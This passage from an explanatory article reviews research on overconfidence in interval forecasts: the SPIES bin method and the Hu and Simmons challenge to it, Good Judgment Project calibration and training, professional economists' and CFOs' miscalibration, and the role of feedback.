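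People take some account of the stated level, but the widths of their intervals seem to change too little. In the 2003 experiment, students gave wider ranges at higher levels, perhaps because each answered at all three levels and could see the contrast. Budescu and Du found that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide, and the 10% intervals in the Paris experiment were also too wide. People who have a normal-sounding range in mind and adjust it only slightly would be expected to produce this pattern.

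Cevolani and Coraci (2025), in *Overconfidence as Truth Approximation*, go further and argue that narrow ranges can be a rational way of getting close to the truth. They score a range by how close its points are, on average, to the true value. In one of Yaniv and Foster's examples, the US government spent $22.5 billion on education, and most people preferred an estimate of $18–20 billion over one of $20–40 billion. The narrow range scores higher, at 0.96 against 0.92.

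If both are 90% intervals, the interval score instead favors the wide range, with 20 against 52 for the narrow one (lower is better). If both are 50% intervals, the penalty is only four points per unit missed, and the narrow range scores better, with 12 against 20. So preferring the narrow range makes sense for people who read an ordinary range as something like a 50% interval. Cevolani and Coraci's measure doesn't depend on the stated level, so it can't be used to decide how wide a 90% interval should be. In their simulation with every number from 1 to 100 equally likely, the best answer was the single number 51.

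### Is the case for overconfidence overstated?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in an essay written with Matthew Mandelkern, argues that much of the evidence for overconfidence comes from the way researchers ask for ranges. He starts from three puzzling findings. People give similar ranges whatever confidence level they are asked for, and in one study their 99% intervals were about as wide as their 75% intervals. People who had given ten 90% intervals expected only about six to be right. Soll and Klayman found that people are better calibrated when asked for separate fractiles than when asked for a range.

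Dorst's explanation is that people's guesses balance accuracy against informativeness, and that what counts as informative depends on the question. If someone asks what range the population of the United Kingdom falls in, "60 to 80 million" is more informative than "50 to 100 million" because it rules out more possibilities. But "50 million" and "60 million" are equally specific answers to a request for a number that is 95% likely to be below the true population, so a narrow answer is more informative only for the range question. Dorst and Mandelkern simulated people who had perfectly calibrated beliefs but guessed in this way, and the simulated people's ranges were far too narrow.

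In the discussion under the essay, one reader objected that people could give 50% ranges in daily life and wider ones when a researcher asks for 90%, so giving the researcher the everyday range is a mistake. Dorst thought the two views were close, since both imply that people's real 90% intervals are wider than the ones they state. Another reader said that people who understand the question and have a reason to be calibrated are irrational if they still answer too narrowly. Dorst replied that most experiments don't pay people in a way that makes honest ranges their best strategy, and that he knew of no good way to do so. He accepted that if people still gave narrow ranges under such payment, it would be a failure of at least local rationality. Payment by the interval score would make honest ranges the best strategy, so researchers could test his claim.

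A third reader became much less sure of his guesses after doing calibration exercises with friends, but he found 90% intervals useless for big decisions. He said an honest interval for a difficult new career would run from a complete waste of time to great success. This is a fair complaint about very wide intervals, but such a decision usually depends more on the chance of each outcome than on the ends of a range.

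Dorst is probably right that a plain range question exaggerates people's overconfidence, but his account doesn't explain all of that overconfidence. Asking for each fractile separately should remove the reward for narrow answers, yet the 80% intervals of Soll and Klayman's participants still contained the true value only 57% of the time. And if the people in the Paris experiment had given narrow intervals to be informative while holding wider, well-calibrated beliefs, they should have guessed that about five of their ten 90% intervals were right, but they guessed eight.

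### What this means for widening by hand

If people give narrow ranges because they want to be informative, they already know more about their uncertainty than their ranges show. They can recover some of that knowledge by asking how many of ten such ranges would contain the truth. A person who answers "six" has a reason to widen the range, and can keep widening it until the answer is "nine". Someone who worries that the result is too vague to be useful can give two ranges, a narrow one labelled 50% and a wide one labelled 90%.

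If small samples are the problem, this self-questioning helps less, because the feeling of confidence comes from the same few cases as the range. It makes more sense to count the cases that came to mind and widen most where there were fewest, or to look up more cases. With 19 comparable cases, the range from the lowest to the highest needs no multiplier.

Starting from a very wide range and cutting it down, as the intelligence analysts' course taught, may help in either situation. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, built a computer tool that does this. Someone other than the estimator sets the starting range. The estimator repeatedly sees two values from it and says which is closer to the truth and how sure they are, and the tool removes the parts of the range that the answers rule out. In four experiments, this greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight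 methods in which people named the values themselves.

Making ranges steadier addresses random variation better than making them wider. One way to do this is to give a range twice, some days apart, then average the two low ends and the two high ends.

A multiplier taken from one kind of question won't suit another. To contain the truth 80% of the time, intervals had to be widened by a factor of about 2.5 when Soll and Klayman asked for a plain range, about 1.6 when they asked for separate fractiles, and about 1.3 when specialists answered the four-step question. These figures are only rough, because different people were answering different questions. But if they hold, someone who used the four-step question and then widened the results by 2.5 would end up with 80% intervals that contain the truth about 99% of the time.

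## The SPIES method, which spreads probability over every outcome

SPIES extends the fixed-value method by dividing all possible values into bins and asking for the probability of each bin, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. A computer or an interviewer then calculates the interval from those probabilities.

Haran and colleagues expected SPIES to help for two main reasons. People who name a range can overlook extreme values, but with bins they have to consider them, even if they assign them 0%. People also judge ranges instead of producing them, and the 100% limit keeps them from giving every bin a high probability.

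### From bins to a 90% interval

Suppose the San Diego visitor fills in seven bins for the number of undergraduates.

| Undergraduates | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 2% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 to 15,000 | 25% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 35% |
| 20,000 to 25,000 | 16% |
| 25,000 to 30,000 | 8% |
| Over 30,000 | 4% |

The rule starts with the most likely bin, 15,000 to 20,000, which has 35%. It then repeatedly adds the more likely of the two neighbouring bins, bringing the total to 60%, then 76%, then 86%. The next bin, 25,000 to 30,000, has 8%, but only 4% is needed to reach 90%, so the rule takes half of it, assuming that all values within a bin are equally likely. Her 90% interval runs from 5,000 to 27,500, which is 2.25 times as wide as the 12,000 to 22,000 she gave when asked for a range. The same answers give an interval at any other confidence level, such as 12,000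 to 20,000 at 50%.

This rule uses as few bins as possible, so the interval is short but not centred. The visitor's interval leaves a 2% chance that the truth lies below it and an 8% chance that it lies above. Her 5th and 95th fractiles, which would optimise her expected interval score, are 6,500 and about 29,400. That range is only slightly wider, so the choice between the two matters little here.

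Open-ended bins are a bigger problem because someone has to decide how wide they are. Haran and colleagues treated theirs as 10°F wide in their first experiment.

### Three experiments

In that experiment, the 103 people in Pittsburgh who predicted a temperature as a range and as two fractiles also assigned probabilities to nine bins, from "below 40°F" to "110°F or above". The 90% intervals from SPIES contained the actual temperature 88% of the time, compared with 74% for the other two methods. The gap between 88% and 90% could be chance.

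The SPIES intervals averaged 32°F wide, compared with 24°F for the ranges and 33°F for the fractiles. SPIES had a higher hit rate than the fractiles without using wider intervals, probably because a few extreme answers inflated the fractile average. Eight of these answers were below 30°F or above 119°F, limits that a SPIES interval could not exceed. The fractile intervals also varied almost twice as much in width as the SPIES intervals, which by itself lowers the hit rate.

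In the second experiment, 116 people recruited online forecast the high temperature in Washington a month later. Of the 24 who gave an ordinary 90% range, 7 (29%) were right. The other 92 used SPIES and were right 74% of the time.

In the third, 334 people in a Pittsburgh laboratory estimated the years in which 16 American presidents of the 20th century were first elected. Each person gave ordinary ranges for eight presidents and assigned probabilities to ten bins, one per decade, for the other eight. They already knew the answers lay between 1900 and 1999, so the bins gave them no new information about the limits. The ordinary ranges contained the correct year 54% of the time, and the SPIES intervals did so 77% of the time.

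SPIES did much better than ordinary ranges in all three experiments, but it removed overprecision only in the first, which is the weakest test because it amounts to a single question. In the other two, the 90% intervals contained the true answer 16 and 13 percentage points less often than they should have. By the normal formula, they still needed to be about 1.4 or 1.5 times as wide.

The midpoints of the SPIES intervals were no closer to the truth than those of the ordinary ranges in any of the experiments. The gain over ordinary ranges therefore came from width, and SPIES worked much like multiplying the width of each range by a constant. In the first experiment, SPIES widened the intervals by a factor of 1.35, and the hit rate rose about as much as a normal distribution predicts for that factor. In the third, the intervals doubled from 18 years to 36, and the hit rate rose from 54% to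 77%. A normal distribution predicts 86%, so either the errors had heavy tails or some of the extra width went to presidents for whom it was less needed.

The extra width was probably worth having. Widening an interval by 18 years adds 18 penalty points to its interval score, and each year by which it misses the true answer adds 20. SPIES therefore scored better on the presidents if it cut the average miss, counting hits as zero, by more than 0.9 years. It produced 23 fewer misses per 100 answers, so the avoided misses needed to average only about four years, or one presidential term.

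### How the bins shape the answer

Whoever designs the form must choose the range the bins cover and the width of each bin. Haran and colleagues varied both in the Washington experiment. Haran's doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, gives the results for each version.

| Values covered, apart from an open bin at each end | Width of each bin | Hit rate | Average width of the 90% interval |
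|---|---|---|---|
| −15°F to 84°F | 5°F | 62% | 25.5°F |
| −15°F to 84°F | 10°F | 81% | 33.4°F |
| −65°F to 134°F | 10°F | 69% | 33.5°F |
| −65°F to 134°F | 20°F | 83% | 45.0°F |

Every version beat the ordinary ranges. With only 21 to 26 people per version, the differences in hit rate between versions could be due to chance, but the differences in interval width were reliable. Doubling the span of the form while keeping 10°F bins did not change the width. Halving the bin size narrowed the intervals by about a quarter, both from 20°F to 10°F and from 10°F to 5°F. People used more bins when the bins were smaller, but not enough to make up for the difference in size. Those who saw 20 bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, against 4.2 for those who saw ten.

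So people's answers seem to reflect partly a habit of using a certain number of bins, not just their beliefs about the temperature. Other studies show the same pattern. On forms with eight to ten bins, the average 90% interval was 3.2 bins wide for Pittsburgh temperatures and 3.6 for presidents. In five later studies by Beidi Hu and Joseph Simmons of the University of Pennsylvania, which asked about football results and other people's preferences, most of the averages were about four bins. This is presumably partly because designers choose bins that suit the quantity. But a designer can probably get wider intervals by using wider bins.

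The form might also contain a hint about the answer. Both sets of Washington bins were centred on 34.5°F, and the true temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F, so somebody who knew nothing about the weather could have done well by favouring the middle of the form. However, people's midpoints were no more accurate with bins than without them, which suggests that few people did this. The presidents experiment is better evidence because the true years were spread over the whole century.

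A form that leaves out possible outcomes is worse than no form. Haran and colleagues give the example of an online calculator from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac. Users entered how much a house would gain in value each year, and the calculator rejected negative numbers until December 2010, by which time average American house prices had fallen by as much as 12% in a year.

Haran admits that designing new bins for every question is cumbersome, but thinks the choice of range isn't critical because every version of SPIES beat ordinary ranges. That supports using SPIES over ordinary ranges, but if the hit rates in the table are even roughly right, the choice of bins can determine whether a 90% interval is slightly or badly overprecise.

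None of the three experiments let people choose their own bins, as a forecaster working alone has to. The Turin students who spread probability only within limits they had set themselves still had 90% ranges that missed about half the time. A forecaster's own bins could also cover too narrow a range, though an open bin at each end helps. It also makes sense to base the outer limits on something other than one's best guess, as Haran and colleagues did when they used Washington's record low and high February temperatures for their narrower form.

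A forecaster can check the effect of bin size by filling in a second form with bins half as wide. If the visitor followed the Washington pattern, her 90% interval would shrink from 22,500 students to about 17,000, even though she had learned nothing new.

### Whether the practice carries over

Haran and colleagues hoped that SPIES would also improve the ordinary ranges people gave later. In the presidents experiment, people who had already used SPIES on eight presidents gave ordinary ranges averaging 20.8 years for the next eight, compared with 15.6 years for people who gave ordinary ranges first. Ranges did not grow steadily wider within either set of eight, so Haran and colleagues concluded that SPIES had changed how people thought about the questions.

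Haran then ran three experiments with a different task. People saw 100 numbers on a screen for two seconds and estimated a range containing 90 of them. In the first experiment, with 155 people, the ranges people gave before using SPIES contained 64% of the numbers. The ranges they gave afterward contained 76% when the numbers were the same and 79% when they were new.

In the other two experiments, practising with SPIES helped only under some conditions. It helped when the practice numbers were bunched in the middle of the form but not when they were spread over all of it, and when people had seen the numbers for two seconds but not for half a second or eight seconds. Haran suspects that SPIES works by creating doubt, which requires people to know something about the answer but not too much. That fits the results, though Haran did not measure doubt directly.

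Hu and Simmons could not reproduce the carryover. They objected that in the presidents experiment people gave the ranges after SPIES later than the other ranges, so they might have grown less sure for some other reason. Their *Supplementary Materials* describe a test in which 1,915 people predicted, for example, what share of respondents would prefer Christmas to Thanksgiving. Everybody gave a best guess, half then filled in bins, and then everybody gave a 90% range for the same question. The ranges averaged 29.3 percentage points for people who had filled in bins and 29.5 for the others. Asking separately for the two fractiles made no difference either.

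This is a larger test with random assignment, though not an exact repeat, because Haran and colleagues looked at ranges for later questions. It also seems a more natural place for the effect to show up. The people who filled in the bins had just given answers that implied an interval of 39.7 points, but minutes later most of them stated a narrower one.

### The case that distributions increase confidence

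That result is a minor part of a larger challenge to SPIES. Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, argue that the earlier experiments measured confidence differently in the groups they compared. One group stated a range, and the researchers calculated a range for the other. People shown many bins may feel they should assign some probability to most of them, even bins they think are impossible, which would widen the calculated interval without making anyone less sure.

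Their ten studies therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. People made a prediction, and a randomly chosen group also filled in bins. Everyone then rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 9 and estimated the chance, from 0% to 100%, that it was right or close to right. In one study, they could also stake a 20-cent bonus on it. Hu and Simmons preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data, and expected to confirm that SPIES reduces overconfidence.

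Filling in bins usually made people more confident. In the second study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their predictions were within five points of the truth 38% of the time, but they thought the chance of this was 60%. Compared with fans who gave only a prediction, those who filled in bins had an average confidence rating 0.58 higher and stated a chance 4.3 percentage points higher. They were also slightly more willing to bet, though that difference could be chance.

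Hu and Simmons then looked for conditions under which the bins would work. In a study of 1,816 people predicting others' preferences, the stated chance rose by 4 to 5 points whether people filled in the bins before or after predicting. In another study, it rose by 4 points both for questions with an obvious answer (do people prefer chocolate or cheese ice cream?) and for harder ones. One study of 1,213 people found no effect.

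Other ways of making people consider alternatives were no better. Asking for a second and third guess tended to increase confidence. Asking how surprising each outcome would be made no reliable difference. Ticking every bin that might contain the answer, without giving probabilities, lowered confidence slightly in one study but not in two later ones on basketball scores. In those two, giving probabilities raised the stated chance by about 5 percentage points, even for people who had ticked the possible bins first. Hu and Simmons conclude that assigning the numbers is what raises confidence, because people see that they have put most of their probability near their prediction and take that as support for it.

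The conference poster *Does Providing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* reports a total of 11,157 participants. Of 46 comparisons between people who filled in bins and people who only made a prediction, 42 showed higher confidence with bins, and 25 of those differences were statistically significant.

The result is solid, but the effect is small. People in these studies were typically already 15 to 30 points overconfident, and filling in bins raised that by at most about 5 points. The effect also faded as people answered more questions. In the study of 1,816 people, the gap in confidence ratings shrank from 0.32 standard deviations on the first question to 0.09 on the fourth, though it held up better for basketball. When Hu and Simmons asked 555 other people for their confidence both before and after filling in bins, more than 60% gave the same answer twice. The rest split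 about evenly between more and less confident, and average confidence did not change reliably. All the participants were online volunteers, so the studies don't show how experts would respond.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

In several studies, Hu and Simmons also used Haran and colleagues' rule to calculate 90% intervals from the bins, and compared their widths with those of ranges other people had stated directly.

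| Study | Quantity predicted | Average stated range | Average interval from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Winning margin, American football | 18.9 points | 38.9 points |
| 2 | Points scored by a football team | 22.3 points | 22.0 points |
| 3 | Share of people with a preference | 36.6% | 41.3% |
| 6 | Points scored by a football team | 22.6 points | 19.4 points |
| 7 | Share of people with a preference | 34.6% | 42.3% |

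The bins gave wider intervals in three studies, similar ones in another and narrower ones in a fifth. Hu and Simmons suggest that the limits of the form kept the intervals narrow for football scores. That explains little, because they had trimmed the stated ranges to the same limits. Bin size is a more plausible explanation, at least for the second study, where most of the bins were only six points wide.

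The paper compares the widths of these intervals but not their hit rates. The hit rates can be roughly estimated for the third study, where about 23% of best guesses came within five percentage points of the truth. If the errors followed a bell curve, a 41-point interval centered on the guess would contain the truth about 77% of the time, and a 37-point interval about 72%. This five-point gain is much smaller than the 23 points that SPIES added on the presidents.

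Hu and Simmons found some support for their suspicion that the form inflates the intervals. More than 60% of the people who first ticked the bins they considered possible then gave probability to bins they had not ticked. But this could also mean that people tick too few bins and the form corrects the mistake, as SPIES is meant to do. Checking how often the truth fell in the unticked bins would help distinguish the two explanations.

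For someone who only wants a better interval, it may not matter whether the extra width reflects a change of mind, since a multiplier doesn't change anyone's mind either. It is more useful to compare the probabilities people put in the bins with what they said afterwards. In five of the studies, each bin was ten points wide, so the bin holding the best guess covers about the same range as "within five points of my guess". The averages below are for people who filled in the bins.

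| Study | Guesses within five points of the truth | Probability put in the bin with the guess | Stated chance of being within five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (preferences, guess first) | 23% | 35% | 51% |
| 7 (preferences) | 26% | 32% | 50% |
| 8 (preferences) | 19% | 37% | 52% |
| 9 (basketball) | 35% | 47% | 62% |
| 10 (basketball) | 42% | 43% | 61% |

The match is not exact, because part of the range around a guess near the edge of a bin falls in the next bin. Adjusting for that would lower the figures in the middle column further. In every study, the bin probabilities were closer to the truth than the chance that the same people stated minutes later. They were still too high in four of the five studies, which fits Soll and colleagues' finding that people's distributions are also overconfident.

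The two sets of results mostly concern different questions. Haran and colleagues showed that an interval calculated from bins usually contains the truth more often than one a person states directly. Hu and Simmons showed that filling in the bins does not make people less sure of their best guess, and often makes them slightly surer. A forecaster who uses SPIES should therefore use the interval calculated from the bins without narrowing it, even if it feels too wide.

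### Later tests of the format

Don Moore, who helped develop SPIES and commented on Hu and Simmons's paper, still uses distributions to measure confidence. Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, describes a study that compares people with large language models by how spread out their distributions are. Moore counts a distribution as overprecise if it is more concentrated than the real one. Measuring confidence this way doesn't depend on whether filling in bins corrects overconfidence.

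Hu and Simmons (2024) ran another ten preregistered studies, with 14,553 people, to compare two common tools for entering probabilities. With sliders, people set a percentage for each bin. With the Distribution Builder, they drop a fixed number of markers into the bins and watch a shape build up. The Distribution Builder produced more accurate distributions. In an earlier poster about this work, *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?* (2020), they identify the sliders with SPIES, so the standard version of SPIES seems to be the weaker tool.

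Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, tested a tool that lets people draw a distribution by clicking and dragging. They compared it with sliders, typed numbers and a curve-adjusting tool like the one on a popular forecasting website. People liked the drawing tool most and reproduced a target shape most accurately with it. Because they were copying a shape and not stating a belief, the errors with the other tools came from the tools. Some of the odd probabilities people give to unlikely bins may therefore be input errors, so the whole shape is worth checking and correcting before calculating an interval.

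## The record of tournaments and professional forecasters

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, and the questions seldom mattered to them. People who forecast regularly and whose forecasts are scored might have less need to widen their intervals. Volunteers in a large tournament on world events were close to calibrated, but economists forecasting more than a year ahead were not, and chief financial officers did about as badly as students do on trivia.

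### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, began a contest in forecasting world events among five university-based teams. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, did so much better than the rest that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years of the project.

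IARPA asked forecasters questions such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. It left out questions whose answers seemed more than 90% certain. The average question stayed open for 114 days, and forecasters could change their answers at any time. They had to give every possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%, as in SPIES. The project ranked forecasters on leaderboards and paid $150 to $250 a year to those who kept participating.

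The forecasters gave probabilities of events rather than intervals. Moore and colleagues took the outcome each forecaster thought most likely, treated its probability as the forecaster's confidence, and checked how often that outcome happened. On average the forecasters were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 2 points, compared with 9 points in a review of earlier studies. Widening an interval is equivalent to moving the probability of a single event towards an even split, and the average forecaster needed to do very little of that.

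Most of the overconfidence came from the most confident forecasts. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. But 7.8% of all forecasts were made with complete certainty, and only 84% of those came true. A 16-point gap on 7.8% of forecasts adds about 1.2 points to the average, which is more than half of the total overconfidence. The most confident forecasts did worst early in a question's life. Never forecasting 100%, especially months ahead, would have helped these forecasters more than lowering every probability a little.

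Overconfidence also varied a lot between individuals. Among people who worked alone without training, it averaged 4.3 points, with a standard deviation of 9.4. If it followed a bell curve, about a third of these people were underconfident. Some of that spread is chance, because the average forecaster answered only 65 questions, but a general instruction to be less sure would surely have made some of them worse. It was also hard to tell who needed that instruction, because self-rated expertise had little to do with calibration, and people with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than people with one.

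### What an hour of training changed

The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. The training took an hour and came before any forecasting. Trainees were advised to look up how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, and use statistical models where they could. They were warned about both overconfidence and excessive caution, and they took a short test with feedback.

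| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved the overconfidence of forecasters who worked alone in this tournament, and the effect lasted all year. It lowered their confidence by only 1.4 points and raised their accuracy by 0.8. The probability experts whom Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested in 1980 seem to have cut their confidence by about 9 points, which would have left the tournament's untrained forecasters nearly 5 points underconfident.

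Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training for four years and measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not). Somebody who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens.

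| Year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 (152 people) | 0.38 (119 people) | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 (194 people) | 0.34 (205 people) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116 people) | 0.32 (97 people) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131 people) | 0.35 (102 people) | 7% |

Lower confidence can explain only a small part of these gains. On a question with two outcomes, a constant gap between confidence and accuracy adds twice its square to the Brier score. Cutting the gap from 4.3 points to 2.0 improves the score by about 0.003, while the trained groups scored 0.02 to 0.05 better. Better handling of the extreme forecasts may have added a little. Most of the improvement must have come from getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

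In the first year, another 113 people received different training that asked them to imagine the best and worst cases and give a sensible 95% interval. It also warned them against overcorrecting. This is the closest the tournament came to teaching people to give wide ranges. Their Brier scores were 11% better than the untrained group's, about the same gain as from the probability training, but Moore and colleagues report that the training had no effect on calibration or overconfidence.

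The advice to look up similar cases may have mattered most. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which of ten principles they had used for a forecast. The 580 explanations that cited comparison classes accompanied forecasts with an average standardized Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all explanations that cited any principle. This is only a correlation, and people can cite comparison classes only where good ones exist, so those questions may be easier. Chang and colleagues also counted only people who had forecast on more than 30 questions, so differences in who kept forecasting could have affected the comparisons.

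### Economists' distributions

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists who make forecasts for a living for predictions about the American economy. For growth, inflation and a few other quantities, its Survey of Professional Forecasters gives them a set of bins, such as 1% to 2%, and they assign a probability to each. This format is much like SPIES.

Professional economic forecasters have not been well calibrated. Campbell and Moore's *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* studies 16,559 of the survey's forecasts, going back to 1968. According to the Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Assuming normal distributions, a bin given 53% of the probability that contains the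 truth only 23% of the time implies that the distribution should be about 2.5 times as wide.

*Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), a notice in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, adds that Campbell and Moore found little sign of optimism. This suggests that widening the forecasts would do more good than moving their centres. Campbell and Moore also split the data in half and gave priority to results that appeared in both halves, so their findings are unlikely to be a product of searching the data for patterns.

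A single figure for all these forecasts hides a large difference between short and long horizons. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes this difference. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the bank, and two colleagues calculated the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each forecaster's distributions for output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022, and divided the squared error of each forecast by that variance. If the forecasters were calibrated, the ratio would average 1.

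Multiplying the stated spread by the square root of the ratio would bring it into line with the errors. The last column of the table shows how often the economists' 90% intervals would contain the truth, calculated from the bell curve.

| Horizon | Squared error ÷ stated variance | Multiplier needed | Implied hit rate of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to two years | 2 to 4 | 1.4 to 2.0 | 76% to 59% |
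| Less than a year | Below 1 | Below 1 | Above 90% |

The same people, using the same form, were overconfident about next year and slightly underconfident about the next few months. A multiplier of 2 would have suited their longest forecasts but made their shortest ones worse. These estimates are rough. For growth, the ratio was reliably above 1 only at horizons of more than six quarters, and for inflation it was never reliably different from 1.

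These ratios imply less overconfidence than Campbell and Moore's figures, partly because the two methods treat near misses differently. If an economist puts most of the probability on 2% to 3% growth and growth turns out to be 3.1%, the forecast counts as wrong in Campbell and Moore's figures, but its squared error is small. The size of the errors is the better guide to how much to widen an interval.

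Economists also disagree widely about how uncertain they should be. In most years, the least uncertain gave distributions for next year's growth with a standard deviation below 1 percentage point, while the most uncertain often went above 2. If these differences were justified, the more uncertain economists would make larger errors. *A Bayesian Approach to Inference on Probabilistic Surveys* by Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro, the paper behind the post, found no relationship between stated uncertainty and accuracy for growth forecasts close to two years ahead, and only a mild one for inflation. As the horizon shortened, the relationship approached the one-to-one match that theory predicts.

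This undermines the case for a multiplier at long horizons. A multiplier preserves relative widths, which is useful when they are informative, as they were in Yaniv and Foster's trivia experiment. But if an economist's wide distribution for growth two years ahead is no more likely to go with a large error than a colleague's narrow one, it would be better to give every forecast the same width, based on past errors at the same horizon.

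*Predicting Inflation* (2010) found that statistical adjustment, a correction of this general kind, improved the survey's inflation distributions at every horizon beyond the current quarter. But for two or more quarters ahead, the adjusted distributions still did no better than a simple forecast of unchanged inflation with a spread around that figure. The space debris expert's stretched ranges had the same weakness.

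### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Among professionals, company executives predicting the stock market have the worst record. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of surveys to collect more than 13,300 probability distributions for the market's return. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. By the normal formula, the intervals would have to be 2.7 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time.

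*Overconfident CFOs*, a McGraw Hill textbook box about the study, gives a 42.2-point spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles of actual returns. It describes the executives as 80% sure that the return would lie "within 14.5% of their forecast", which could mean a range 14.5 or 29 points wide. If returns followed a bell curve, the narrower range would contain the return about 34% of the time and the wider one about 62%, so only the narrower range fits the 36% hit rate.

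To correct fully, an executive who expected a return of 6% would therefore have had to give an 80% range of roughly −15% to 27%, instead of the typical range of about −1% to 13%. A reader would learn little from the wider range except that shares can rise or fall, but it would have scored much better. Under the bell curve, a range 2.7 times as wide would have lowered the average interval score from about 5.1 standard deviations to 3.5, and one 1.5 times as wide would have lowered it to 4.3.

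The 13,300 answers cover only about ten years of stock market history, including the financial crisis, and all the executives surveyed at the same time were predicting the same number. The exact hit rate is therefore less certain than the sample size suggests. But McGraw Hill notes that the executives substantially underestimated the possible errors even in calmer periods. When markets were turbulent, they lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and their calibration was at its worst. Executives who were miscalibrated about the market were also miscalibrated about their own firms.

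Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. When the market's return fell outside a finance chief's range, that person's later ranges were considerably wider. Benefits Canada, a trade publication, cites figures from the paper showing that those who missed widened their ranges by 7.5 percentage points on average and needed another 23.1 to be calibrated. If they started from a range of about 14.5 points, they made it about 1.5 times as wide when it should have been about 3 times as wide. Their widening is close to the factor of 1.4 or 1.5 seen in the laboratory after one round of feedback. Even the finance chiefs with the longest track records never became calibrated.

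Boutros, Graham and Harvey report in *Managerial Recalibrations* that finance chiefs narrow their ranges after a hit, though by less than they widen them after a miss. They also tend to move the end that failed, lowering the bottom of the range if the return fell below it. These are sensible reactions, but some of this pattern could appear even if nobody learned anything. Someone who happens to give an unusually narrow range is more likely to miss, and their next range will probably be wider because it will be closer to their usual width. In the same way, an unusually wide range is more likely to hit, and the next one will probably be narrower.

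### Why quick feedback might matter

A forecaster who widens their intervals after each miss and narrows them after each hit will end up calibrated if the two steps are in the right proportion. An 80% interval should hit four times for every miss, so one widening has to cancel four narrowings. For example, the forecaster could make the interval 20% wider after each miss and about 4.5% narrower after each hit. For a 90% interval, one widening has to cancel nine narrowings. The forecaster doesn't have to estimate the right multiplier, and the rule keeps working if their habits change.

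Widening intervals in response to results takes many results. Somebody whose 80% intervals contain the true value 36% of the time would widen them by about 10% per result at first, and by less as the hit rate improved. Reaching 2.7 times the original width would take well over ten results. A weather forecaster gets a result every day, but a finance chief forecasting one-year returns gets about one independent result a year, so the adjustment would take much of a career.

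Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler found that meteorologists' probabilities of rain for the next day closely matched how often it rained. Their average Brier score was 0.13. Moore and colleagues compare this with 0.14 for the Good Judgment Project's forecasts in the last week of each question and 0.10 on the last day. This comparison slightly favors the project, because much of the uncertainty about world events has usually been resolved by then. The Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are, so similar scores do not prove similar calibration.

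Moore and colleagues' forecasters were well calibrated from the start. In the first month they were 59% confident and 57% right, and further years of feedback made no measurable difference. These data only weakly support the researchers' strong suspicion that regular feedback explains why the forecasters did so well. Feedback may have helped people keep what they learned in training, but it doesn't explain why the untrained forecasters' confidence was already within 5 points of their accuracy.

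The question format is not a sufficient explanation either, since the economists also spread their probability over every outcome. The length of the forecast seems to matter more. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later worked on the Good Judgment Project, had earlier studied political experts and found them overconfident by 12 points on average. Experts making long-term forecasts in their own field were overconfident by more than 20 points, and people making short-term forecasts outside their field by about 3. Tetlock's experts had little feedback and nobody paid them for accuracy, so they differed from the tournament's volunteers in more than forecast length. But the economists had the same job and used the same form for forecasts of every length, and they were overconfident only about the more distant future.

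### Why a group's average may need the opposite correction

The Good Judgment Project's researchers made individual forecasters less confident through training, but when they combined the forecasts, they extremized the result, pushing it towards 0% or 100%. In 2014, Jon Baron, the psychologist who doubted that any mathematical fix would work for Gelman's ranges, and three of the project's researchers published a paper arguing for extremizing. Moore and colleagues describe the paper as providing both a theoretical justification and empirical evidence.

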